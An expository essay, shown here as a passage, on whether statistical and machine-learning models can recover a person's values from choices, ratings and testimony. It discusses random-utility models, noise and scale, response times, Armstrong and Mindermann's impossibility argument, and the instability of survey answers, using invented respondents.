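# Can machine learning recover individual values from stated preferences and testimony?

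## Values, preferences and what people report about them

Economists, psychologists and survey researchers have long asked people what they want and treated the answers as data. With machine learning, a researcher can also fit a statistical model to those answers, or give them to a language model, to predict what a particular person would choose. Whether the model has learned what that person values is a separate question, which much of the technical literature skips. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences in place of values. The tilt towards preferences is unsurprising, because the sample consists of papers citing four well-known works on training models from human feedback, and the annotators agreed only about three-quarters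 of the time on whether a paper defined value. Still, the papers clearly blur the two terms, which have different meanings.

An invented respondent, Ana, helps distinguish values, preferences and reports about them. Ana is 34 and is filling in an online survey. One question asks her to choose between a job at a logistics firm and one at a public library. The firm would pay €9,200 a year more but require ten more hours a week. Ana has worked in both kinds of workplace, and she picks the library. A later question asks her to rate, from 0 to 10, how good her life would be as a parent. Ana has no children. She answers 6 and comments that family matters to her, but so do her evenings.

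### Preference, value and utility

Ana expresses a preference when she chooses the library. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and ranks one thing against another. Ana is ranking what she expects to get out of each job more than the jobs themselves. In the entry's example, a person is offered a batch of wood or a crate of bricks, and her preference depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter.

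In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list several things that preferring an option can mean: being disposed to choose it, liking it more, and judging it better all things considered. Ana might like the library job better and yet judge that she ought to take the logistics job, because her mother needs the money. If a survey asks which job she "prefers", she has to decide which of these to report.

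A value is something Ana cares about and would endorse caring about, and it gives her reasons across many choices. If she values free time, that bears on which job she takes, how far out of town she lives and whether she has a child. A preference covers only one comparison, and she need not endorse it. Ana may reliably reach for her phone at midnight, and so prefer it to sleep in the sense that she is disposed to choose it, while wishing that she didn't. Philosophers disagree about what valuing consists in. The paper *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* surveys accounts that differ in whether they stress judging a thing good, being motivated to get it, or having emotions that respond to it. The definition here is looser than most of those and doesn't choose among them.

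Utility is a number representing how much an outcome is worth to a person. In the weakest version, the numbers only rank outcomes. If the library gets 2 and the logistics firm gets 1, then 200 and 7 would give the same ranking. In a stronger version, the differences between numbers also have meaning, as they do on a thermometer, so one could ask whether Ana's step from logistics to library is bigger than her step from library to no job. Even then, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Utility need not be selfish. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, points out that the economic concept places no restriction on what people seek, and Ana's utility could rise when her colleagues get a fairer rota.

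There is an old dispute about whether these numbers describe anything in Ana's head. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) describes a realist view, on which utilities are psychologically real and Ana prefers the library *because* it has more utility for her. On the rival view, which is more common in economics, the preferences come first and the utilities merely represent them. If the realist view is right, a successful model may have found a quantity Ana really has. Otherwise it has found a compact summary of her rankings, which may be useful but does not explain why she has them.

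### What each form of data records

Researchers collect several kinds of report from people like Ana, and the kinds differ in what they pin down.

| Form of data | What Ana does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Picks the library over the logistics firm | Which option came out ahead, without the margin |
| Rating | Gives life as a parent 6 out of 10 | A position on a scale that Ana reads in her own way |
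| Value questionnaire | Marks "having time to myself" as very important | The importance she gives a general aim, apart from any particular option |
| Self-testimony | Writes that her evenings matter because she paints then | What she values and why, in her own words |
| Experience testimony | Describes the night calls at the logistics firm and how she felt about them | What an outcome was like, and how good, for someone who lived through it |

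Fixed questions make people's answers comparable because everyone sees the same wording and answer boxes. If Ana answers 6 and her neighbour answers 8, the difference isn't due to their being asked different questions. Open interviews give up this comparability but let respondents bring up what they think is important, including things no questionnaire would have a box for, such as Ana's painting. A single anecdote can also connect a fact, a constraint and a reason. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It began by asking for the person's life story and asked follow-up questions along the way. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

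Unlike the rest, experience testimony can inform other people's valuations as well as describe the speaker's own. Villiger describes a diner wondering whether to try shellfish who doesn't know what an allergic reaction is like. She can judge how bad it would be from descriptions by people who have had one. Ana can give this kind of testimony about both jobs, but not about parenthood, which philosophers often cite as a transformative experience, one that nobody can fully know the character of in advance. Her 6 for parenthood is still a stated preference, and in a spreadsheet it looks the same as a rating of the library.

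### Saying and doing

A stated preference is one a person expresses in answer to a question, a choice task or a rating scale. A revealed preference is one she shows by real conduct, such as signing a contract. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One objection is that people seem to have preferences between things they can never choose between. For example, someone can prefer winning one lottery prize to another, though no one gets to pick which prize comes up.

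The main practical reason for asking people about their preferences is that they can answer about options they have never faced. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, note that a survey designer can vary the features of an option and ask about policies that no government has yet tried. Nothing Ana has done settles how she ranks her present life against parenthood. Her working life is not much clearer. If she took the library post in 2021, she may have wanted the hours, or perhaps no other employer called back. Jobs also differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which feature led to the choice.

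The standard complaint against stated preferences is that people do not always do what they say they will. Economists call this hypothetical bias and have measured it mostly with money. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) pooled 28 studies that used the same method to obtain hypothetical and actual payments. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35, so a typical group that would actually pay €100 would say €135. A few ratios were far higher. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later meta-analysis of 87 studies, estimates that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two.

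Retirement is a weightier case than small payments. In 2016 the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey of older people, asked some respondents under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health were good, and if it were poor. The 2018 wave recorded what had happened. Using the stated chances, Méango and colleagues report that poor health raises the probability of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates based on what people did are smaller. The effect is larger among people in their fifties than among those close to retirement age.

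Value, as defined above, is what a person would endorse, so Ana's considered answer can sometimes be better evidence of it than her behaviour. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young social media users, participants divided ten coins among types of news and then spent one minute with a mock feed of eight posts. The study counted a gap wherever someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or none. But a minute of scrolling is weak evidence of what anyone wants, and such a person's coins may reflect her values better than her clicks do. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues make the same point about seat belts in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026). People who think life is priceless sometimes fail to buckle up because of inattention or weak self-control.

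Exaggerated answers can still be informative. Méango and colleagues imagine two job-seekers who are shown a series of hypothetical offers. One reports a 90% chance of accepting every offer, and the other reports 90% when the wage is high and 10% when it isn't. Both may be exaggerating, but the wage clearly matters more to the second.

### From answers to a model

To fit a model to answers like these, a researcher describes each option by its attributes, here pay and weekly hours, and gives each attribute a weight. The weighted attributes add up to a score, and a formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability of choosing one option over the other. A computer then adjusts the weights to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. A few answers from Ana would leave her weights very uncertain, so the model also uses other respondents' answers. *Personalize at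 Test Time* (2026), a paper on image generation, defines each user's weights as λ = G + b, where G is common to all users and b is that user's deviation from it. A penalty keeps b small unless the user's choices support a larger one. This usually improves prediction when data are scarce, but it also means that a model with only six answers from Ana largely describes other people.

A language model can simulate an individual without any change to its weights. Park and colleagues put a participant's interview transcript, survey answers or both into the prompt, held back the question under test, and instructed the model to answer as that person would. Anything such a simulation, or digital twin, adds to the participant's own words comes from the model's earlier training on other people's writing. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model, adjusting its weights on other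 participants' answers to the same questions it would face. Here too, the interview and survey material helped predict what participants said in a survey but not what they did in economic games. With both in the prompt, the simulations matched 72.8% of participants' answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American attitude survey, against 60.4% with demographic facts alone. In the games, which were played for real money, the average error was 0.29 with the extra material and 0.27 without it, while participants who repeated the games two weeks later differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

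### Three grades of recovery

A model can learn about Ana at three levels from her stated preferences and testimony. It may predict her answers, estimate the rates at which she trades one good for another, or identify the values that explain both her answers and her trade-offs.

A model might correctly predict that Ana will pick the library using only her age and the fact that people who answered earlier questions as she did mostly favour short hours. The logistics job would pay €9,200 more but require 460 extra hours over 46 working weeks, which is €20 per extra hour. If pay and hours are all that distinguish the jobs for her, her choice implies that an hour of her time is worth at least €20 to her. The rate could be €21 or €80, so a correct prediction doesn't determine it, and some successful predictors contain no usable rate at all. *Functional effects models* (2025) warns that the output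 of a machine-learning predictor is usually not interpretable as a utility.

Even if the survey kept varying the pay until the model correctly settled on €30 an hour, the model's estimate would not explain why Ana turns down the longer job. She may value free time, or she may have made a costly mistake at the logistics firm and fear making another, since in her experience long hours come with responsibilities she could fail at. Either reason would lead her to refuse the longer job, possibly at the same €30. To tell them apart, someone would have to offer her a job with short hours and heavy responsibility, which she would accept if she cared about time and refuse if she feared failing. If she would gladly be rid of the fear, it may not be one of her values.

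A model can get better at predicting people's choices while its trade-offs move further from theirs. Abdel Haq and colleagues showed Americans pairs of completed life stories, with income, age at death and other details varied at random, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They put the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, asking it once to answer immediately and once to reason first. Reasoning slightly raised the correlation with a random respondent's choice, from 0.33 to 0.36. But after reasoning, the model responded to differences in longevity about twice as strongly as people did and to differences in income a little less strongly, so its choices implied giving up more than twice as much income for a longer life as people's did. Its immediate answers implied an amount within 50% of the human figure.

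A researcher may also estimate a trade-off well from answers that are individually hard to predict. Respondents who saw the same pair of stories again four weeks later chose the same life only 74% of the time, so no model could have predicted single answers very reliably. But random answering of this kind weakens the measured responses to income and to longevity in the same proportion, so the ratio between them, which gives the trade-off, stays the same.

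These results describe Americans on average. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they cannot establish the preferences of specific individuals. When they gave GPT-5.4 a respondent's demographic details and answers to eight questions about attitudes to topics such as money, work and risk, its performance did not meaningfully improve.

The missing reason matters most when the options are new. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that without knowing why people prefer what they do, a model is unlikely to extend their preferences to new options in ways they would endorse. Parenthood is a new option for Ana. If she chose her job for the free time, years of interrupted evenings count heavily against having a child. If she chose it out of fear of failure, the decision depends largely on whether she expects to be a bad mother, which can't be inferred from the figure of €30 an hour.

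## What choices and ratings determine, and what they leave open

If Ana refused every offer below €30 for an extra hour of work and accepted every offer above it, a researcher could conclude that her rate is €30. In practice, she might refuse €32 in one question and accept €28 a few minutes later, so a model has to treat both answers as noisy signs of a single rate. What the model can recover then depends heavily on what its designer assumes about the noise.

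### From noisy choices to utilities

Economists mostly use a random-utility model, which adds a random part to each option's weighted attribute score and assumes that Ana picks the option with the higher total. The random part covers lapses of attention and anything that matters to Ana but was left out of the survey, such as the bus ride to work. By 1976, McFadden had already surveyed such models in *Quantal Choice Analysis*.

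The most common version assumes that the random parts are independent and follow one particular bell-like curve. The probability that Ana chooses A over B then follows from the two scores, u(A) and u(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Statisticians call this pairwise form the Bradley-Terry model. Equal utilities give a 50% chance of choosing A. The chance rises to about 73% if A's utility is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of language models fit the same formula to people's judgements about which of two replies is better.

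The fitting method described earlier, which makes people's actual answers as probable as possible, is called maximum likelihood. Suppose Ana sees the same two jobs ten times and picks the library seven times. If her chance of picking it were 50% each time, her exact sequence of answers would have a probability of about 0.0010. At 70% the probability would be 0.0022, and at 90% it would be 0.0005. The best fit is 70%, which corresponds to a utility difference of 0.85. In a real survey the pairs differ, so the computer maximises the product of the probabilities of all the answers.

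The method fails if Ana is perfectly consistent. When she picks the library ten times out of ten, a larger difference in value always fits her choices better than a smaller one, so the estimate grows without limit. The researcher then has to add a penalty on large values or use other people's answers to limit the estimate.

### Two people with the same trade-off

Suppose Ana now compares pairs of life stories that differ in income and in age at death. Her fitted weights are 2.0 on the logarithm of income and 0.04 on each year of life. The logarithm makes a given percentage rise count equally at any income. Dividing 0.04 by 2.0 gives 0.02, so she values an extra year of life about as much as a 2% rise in income. Ben, another invented respondent, has weights of 1.0 and 0.02, which give the same 2%.

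Ana and Ben each choose between a life on €30,000 a year that ends at 90 and a life on €40,000 a year that ends at 60. For Ana, the extra thirty years add 1.2 and the lower income takes away 0.58. The difference is 0.62 in favour of the longer life, which she picks about 65% of the time. Ben's difference is half as large, and he picks the longer life 58% of the time. If the income in the shorter life rose to about €54,700, both would pick each life half the time.

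So the researcher knows how Ben trades income against years, but not why his answers are closer to random. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain the problem by writing a person's utility as her underlying weights times the attributes, plus noise whose size can differ from person to person. Utility has no units, so multiplying the expression by a constant changes no choice. A model can therefore estimate the weights only relative to the size of the noise. Ben may care half as much as Ana about both income and long life, or he may care just as much and answer with twice the noise. He may also be answering carefully, but based on details that the researcher left out of the model.

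Many published papers claim to have separated differences in taste from differences in noise, but Hess and Train argue that those claims are wrong. The usual tool, the generalized multinomial logit, typically gives each person a multiplier that raises or lowers all of that person's weights together, and researchers interpret variation in the multiplier as variation in noise. But weights can also move together because of taste. For example, appliance buyers who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing. A model that can represent such links only through the multiplier mixes them with differences in noise.

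The table sets out what a researcher can learn from choices alone, assuming that the random-utility model is right.

| Quantity | Do choices settle it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two options has more utility | Yes | Ana picks the longer life more than half the time |
| Size of a difference | Only relative to the noise | 0.62 for Ana on the two lives |
| Ratio of two weights | Yes | A year is worth 2% of income to Ana and to Ben |
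| Zero | No | Adding 50 to every option changes no choice |
| Unit | No | Doubling the weights and the noise changes no choice |
| Comparison between people | No | Ben may care less than Ana or answer more noisily |

The lack of a fixed zero is harmless for most purposes. *A simple model of choice* (2019), a statistics tutorial, starts with two options whose utilities are 3 and 1, then adds 50 to both. The chance of choosing the option with the higher utility is 92% before and after. Bradley-Terry uses a slightly different noise curve and would give 88%. Software has the researcher choose one option as a baseline and measure the others against it. In a model with four options, the statistics package Stata therefore estimates only three constants.

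The last row is a bigger problem because many uses of the numbers involve adding them across people. Manski notes that economists commonly presume utilities are comparable between individuals, although Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. If a researcher adds Ana's and Ben's fitted utilities, Ana has twice as much influence as Ben over the weights given to income and years, possibly just because she was attentive that day.

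Even the top row of the table depends on how the noise is distributed. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) state in *Time Will Tell* that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without making assumptions about this distribution. Suppose the logistics job is really better for Ana by 0.1, but she overrates the library job by 0.3 on 70% of occasions and underrates it by 0.7 on the other 30%. Her errors average out to zero, yet she picks the worse job 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model rules this out by assuming that errors of the same size are equally likely in either direction.

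### What timing and repetition add

We can learn more by recording how long Ana takes to answer. People tend to decide faster when they care more about the difference between the options, and psychologists model this with drift-diffusion. In this model, evidence about the two options builds up with random jitter, drifting towards the better option at a speed v equal to the utility difference. Ana answers when the total reaches a boundary at b or −b, and b is larger for a more cautious person. The chance of choosing the better option is the Bradley-Terry formula with 2bv in place of the utility difference, so choices alone determine only the product of v and b.

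Response times can help distinguish whether Ben cares less than Ana or is merely hastier. If he cares half as much, his drift is half as fast, and if he is hasty, his boundaries are half as far away. In either case, he chooses the longer life 58% of the time. But in the model, his average time to choose between the two lives above is about the same as Ana's if he cares less, and about a quarter of hers if he is hasty.

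This comes closer to comparing Ana's utilities with Ben's, but the model has to assume that the random noise in decisions is the same size for everyone. Without that assumption, the drift has no common unit. Differences in reading speed also complicate the comparison, since a slow reader resembles a cautious one. Echenique and colleagues, who want the average preference of a crowd in which each person may answer only once, further assume that everybody has the same boundary. They tested their method on 98 people choosing between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. With 5,000 answers, their estimated weights had a similarity of 0.998 to the target, where 1 means that the weights are in exactly the right proportion. This was a small gain over a fit to choices alone, which scored about 0.994. The target was itself the average of weights fitted to each participant's choices, so the test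 can't show that response times recover something choices miss.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model that adapts to a new person from examples in the prompt cannot adapt correctly to every possible person from choices alone, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. Here too the boundaries are the same for everyone. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that response times let a model learn from fewer answers, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them as a rough signal of preference strength, without modelling the whole decision.

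If the researcher repeats a question and Ben gives the same answer every time, he isn't careless, and whatever makes him hard to predict is probably something stable that the model omits. If he keeps switching, the researcher can better measure his inconsistency but still can't tell whether he cares little about the choice or his answers are noisy.

### What ratings add and assume

A rating, unlike a choice between two options, carries some information about the margin by which a person prefers one to the other. Train, in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, treats ticking a number from 1 to 5 as a choice among the five numbers. A common model divides Ana's utility scale at a set of cut-off points, and she ticks the number whose range contains her utility for the option.

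Suppose Ana rates the library job 8 out of 10, the logistics job 6 and having no job 2. We can infer that the step from no job to logistics is twice as big as the step from logistics to the library only if each rating covers an equally wide range of value. If she hates giving top marks, the ratings near 8 may cover wider ranges, and the two steps could be the same size. The order of the three options is the same however wide the ranges are.

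Ratings can also show how someone trades one good against another, even if we don't know what a 7 means to her, as long as she means the same thing by it each time. If Ana gives a 7 both to a life on €50,000 a year that ends at 70 and to a life on €41,000 a year that ends at 80, then the ten extra years are worth roughly €9,000 a year to her. The figure is approximate because she may give a 7 to lives she values slightly differently.

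Comparing Ana's ratings with Ben's also requires that both understand the labels the same way. Ana may keep 10 for the best life she can imagine, while Ben gives it to any life without serious trouble. Both problems affect averages. Suppose one job gets a 5 from each of them, and another gets a 2 from Ana and a 9 from Ben. The second job has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. If Ben's 9 is worth a 7 on Ana's scale and his 5 is still worth a 5, the second average drops to 4.5 and the order flips. Labelling the bottom of the scale "worst possible life" doesn't give it a true zero either, because each respondent has to imagine that life for herself.

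### When one model covers several people

The earlier examples gave Ana her own weights. With few answers per person, researchers often fit one set of weights to everyone, which can predict individual choices badly when people want different things. Suppose Ana prefers the library by a utility difference of 2, and Ben prefers the logistics firm by 2. Their pooled answers split evenly, so the fitted difference is 0. The model then predicts that each of them will pick their favourite half the time, when they actually pick it 88% of the time.

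With a third person, the pooled model may rank the options wrongly even for the group. If two people prefer A by 1.5 and one prefers B by 4, average utility favours B by a third of a point. But A gets 55% of the pooled choices, because the third person can't choose B more than 100% of the time, however strongly she feels. Echenique and colleagues note that even with unlimited data, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit converges to a Borda ranking, which orders options by how often they win comparisons rather than by average utility. Whether average utility is the better target depends on how utilities compare between people, which choices don't show.

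In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out exactly what anonymous answers leave open. They consider a pair of options on which respondents split 50/50. Every respondent may be tossing a coin, half may firmly prefer A and half B, or nobody may have a strict preference, because the options tie or are on a par, but the form requires an answer. These cases produce identical data, so no analysis of the data can separate them.

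Two changes to the survey can distinguish a population split between firm preferences from one whose members answer at random. The first is to ask each person the same question twice, so that researchers can compare how often people disagree with themselves and how often they disagree with strangers. In an evenly split population with firm preferences, strangers disagree half the time and nobody disagrees with themselves, whereas if everyone answers at random, both rates are 50%. The gap between the rates measures stable disagreement. The second change is to let people abstain, which then shows how many had no strict preference. In simulations, a program with access only to forced, anonymous choices did little better than chance at deciding whether to average out the noise, tailor the model to individuals or ask more questions, and it needed both changes to get all of these right. The proof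 assumes that repeated answers are independent, but respondents who remember their earlier answers will look more settled than they are.

A less drastic remedy is the mixed logit model, which assumes that each person has their own weights and estimates how those weights are distributed across the population. Hess and Train cite a theorem that a mixed logit can approximate any choice model as closely as one likes. This flexibility helps with prediction, but it also makes a close fit poor evidence that the weights describe what anybody values, since the model could have fitted almost any pattern.

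### Values, mistakes and the limits of conduct

The models so far assume that Ana tends to choose what she wants more, with random errors that favor neither direction. But people also make mistakes that consistently lean one way, and a researcher whose model allows only for random errors will interpret those mistakes as preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a researcher could learn about someone's values without assuming anything about how she errs.

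They assume the researcher knows what the person would do in every situation, which is far more than anyone will ever know. They call this her policy, and Ana's would include her answers to every possible survey question. They then suppose that the policy comes from two hidden things, a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it. The planner turns those wants into conduct, with whatever biases she has. The researcher sees only the policy and has to work out both.

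Without limits on the planner, any reward function at all will fit. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy regardless. Ana's refusal of the longer job, along with everything else she does, is compatible with each of these descriptions:

- She values free time, among other things, and chooses reasonably well.
- She values nothing and follows a fixed set of rules, one of which is to refuse long hours.
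- She values doing exactly what she in fact does.
- She values the opposite of what she appears to, and reliably picks the option she wants least.

These descriptions differ far more than two scales with different zeros do. An assistant that accepted the last description would push Ana into the longer job. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that whichever policy an assistant follows, some reward function it can't rule out would make its mistake at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

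Preferring the simplest description, as scientists do when several theories fit, doesn't rule out the strange ones in the list. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Any such program also yields the policy, with a trivial extra step, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The strange descriptions need little more than that program. "Follow these rules and want nothing" adds only a few symbols to the rules. The reversed Ana only requires a minus sign in front of both the sensible reward function and the sensible planner, which leaves her conduct the same and barely lengthens the program.

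The remaining premise is that the sensible description is much longer than the strange ones, because it has to specify where Ana is biased and by how much. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would need thousands of such details. It would also have to define what counts as a bias, which people disagree about. In a 1974 study, participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

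This premise is the weakest part of the case, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A long description can still be the shortest one that produces the policy. If Ana's conduct comes from her values and biases, the most compact set of rules for reproducing it might have to contain them, and "follow these rules and want nothing" would then be slightly longer than the true description. That objection seems right, but it does little to rule out the reversed Ana. Her description would be longer than the sensible Ana's by only a couple of minus signs, which is a weak reason for believing anything about a person.

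In a follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong points out that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one people use. Likewise, the choice between tied descriptions of Ana doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict her answers, but it does matter to someone who wants to act on her values.

### Ways to narrow the possibilities

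Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values requires what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people want or what counts as choosing well that nobody can deduce from observation alone. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree. It is therefore useful to ask which assumptions a given method makes and how much they allow it to infer.

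Even weak assumptions about error can rule out many of the values that would otherwise fit a person's choices. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people are more likely to choose the option with more utility. Few people would object to that assumption, and it rules out the reversed Ana. Richer models allow for consistent mistakes. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models each person as having one stable ranking and departing from it in a structured way. Under that model, a researcher can recover the ranking by comparing how often people choose an option from a pair with how often they choose it when a third option is present. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) starts from a list of types, each with its own way of choosing, and sets out when choice frequencies reveal what share of a population belongs to each. Repeated choices also reveal how each type randomises.

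Both results depend on the researcher having described the mistakes correctly in advance. Part of that description is ordinary psychology, which other experiments could check, but part is a judgement. If Ana always favours the job she already has, her choices are consistent with a researcher calling it inertia and correcting for it, or calling it loyalty and counting it among her values.

Méango and colleagues assume much less, because they want to know what people will do, not what they value. They assume only that the same hidden traits shape a person's survey answers, exaggerated or not, and her later behavior. They then compare people whose answers follow the same pattern. In their retirement data, the combined estimates were close to those from behavior alone. But the method doesn't require them to judge whether someone who retires early is making a mistake.

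Another option is to examine how a person decides as well as what she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that his hand is even better. If Alice were a computer program, researchers could check whether it calculates from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but they would have to trust that a variable labelled as an estimate of the cards really is one. Human brains have no such labels, though response times give limited evidence about how people decide.

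Language models might supply the missing assumptions from their training. They have learned from vast amounts of writing in which people explain each other's wants and excuse each other's mistakes, so they should judge the reversed Ana to be as absurd as a human reader would. But the normative assumptions would then all come from that writing, and Ana may not share them. Models also make trade-offs of their own. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between 240 pairs of hotel rooms on a user's behalf, and worked out how much each model would pay for features such as a harbour view. The amounts were generally higher than those from an earlier study of human guests, which covered only one hotel in Hong Kong. They fell when the prompt described the user as a student on a budget and rose for a business traveller whose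 company was paying. The experiment didn't test whether a model can tell anyone's values from their mistakes, but it suggests that a model given little information about Ana will make trade-offs that aren't hers.

The same study contains an example of a normative assumption in use. Some smaller models made choices that implied a preference for higher prices, and often picked whichever room came first. Reusens and colleagues called the implied values illogical and excluded those models. This was surely sensible, but the choices alone didn't require it, and the decision relied on a belief about what a reasonable chooser wants.

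The most direct way to learn about Ana's values is to ask her. If she says that she turned down the longer job because she is afraid of failing and wishes she weren't, she has told the researcher something about which part of her conduct reflects her values. Observing more of her job choices might never show this as clearly. On Armstrong and Mindermann's account, however, her statement is just more conduct, and the reversed Ana would say the same words and mean the opposite. To use the statement as evidence about her values, the researcher has to assume that she is sincere and understands herself reasonably well.

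That is also a normative assumption, though a much more modest one than a full theory of her biases, and it fits a definition of value based on what she would endorse. It can't hold without exception. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases, and that even the order of the questions can change what they say about their own values. If Ana describes herself differently depending on whether the question about her mother comes first or last, a researcher who wants to take her at her word has to decide which account to accept.

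## Whether an answer expresses a preference

People sometimes answer questions they have never thought about, so an answer doesn't always express a view they held before being asked. These answers look the same in the data as considered ones, so a model that learns to predict them all may learn very little about what anyone prefers.

### Four things an answer may be

A settled preference is one Ana already has before she is asked, and which she would express again next month or if the question were worded differently. A constructed preference is one she forms while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A measurement artefact is an answer that misleads because of a fault in the measurement, such as the respondent misreading the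 scale.

The obvious way to tell these apart is to check whether people repeat their answers. Each has cases that the check gets wrong:

- Ana has preferred short hours for years. She rates the library job 8 on Monday and 6 on Thursday, because on Thursday she had just rated her dream job. Her preference is settled, and only her use of the scale has moved.
- A questionnaire always asks Ana about parenthood straight after a question about her mother, and she always answers 8. After a question about her painting, she would have said 4. She constructs the preference afresh each time, and it comes out the same because the questionnaire never changes.
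- A survey asks Ben to rate a pension formula he has never heard of. He ticks the middle box every time, so his non-attitude looks perfectly stable.
- A woman who rates chatbot replies takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while the developers also had emotional support in mind. She gives the same scores next month, under any wording that keeps the word "helpful", and in any order.

The last case comes from *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether ratings of AI outputs reflect preferences at all. A rater has a settled preference for informative replies and takes "helpful" to mean informative. The artefact arises when a developer records her preference as one for helpful replies. Repeating the question can't expose the mistake, so someone would have to ask her what she took "helpful" to mean, or compare her scores with other people's on replies that comfort without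 informing.

### Answers that change between surveys

The idea of a non-attitude goes back to *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964). An American election study had asked the same people the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in successive surveys, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered at random. Converse estimated from voting records that about 90% of members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

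People's answers four years apart resembled each other as much as their answers two years apart, which suggests that their opinions weren't gradually drifting. Converse therefore proposed that some people held a fixed opinion on each issue while everyone else answered at random. He tested this on a question about whether government or private enterprise should provide things like housing and electrical power, because he thought real changes of mind were least likely there. The model fitted the answers almost perfectly and implied that fewer than 20% of the electorate held a real opinion on the question. It fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who had genuinely changed sides.

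Another possible explanation is that the questions were badly written. In reply, Converse found that people who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers to the standard questions on it, so the questions worked for some people. But people who care about an issue may also be better at guessing what an unclear question means, so bad wording could still explain some of the instability.

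In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) argue that neither poor question wording nor changes in which considerations come to mind are the main reason people's survey answers change. They asked people the same two-option question twice within a single survey, with similar questions in between to disguise the repeat. On average across 53 surveys, 23% of respondents changed their answer within minutes. In four experiments, improving the question wording made no significant difference. Putting the same lead-in question before both copies, which should have brought the same considerations to mind each time, did not help either.

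Jenke and King attribute much of the switching to randomness in how people decide. In one experiment, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and Candidate B a one in four chance. Respondents then voted in four such races. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% did not do so. Across eight similar experiments, about half did not. Some of these people may have been hedging deliberately rather than choosing at random. But the result makes it hard to infer from a changed answer that someone has no preference, since many respondents knew which candidate was the better bet and didn't choose that candidate every time.

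Respondents were also less consistent when they answered quickly, and those who spent two seconds on a question were about as consistent as if they had answered at random. The share who switched answers fell as people took longer, but levelled off at around 22% after ten seconds.

### Preferences that depend on how someone asks

The method of asking can also push constructed preferences in a consistent direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed this with pairs of bets in which both bets were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

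In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% never made it. The researchers found that no rates of random error in choosing and pricing fitted the results.

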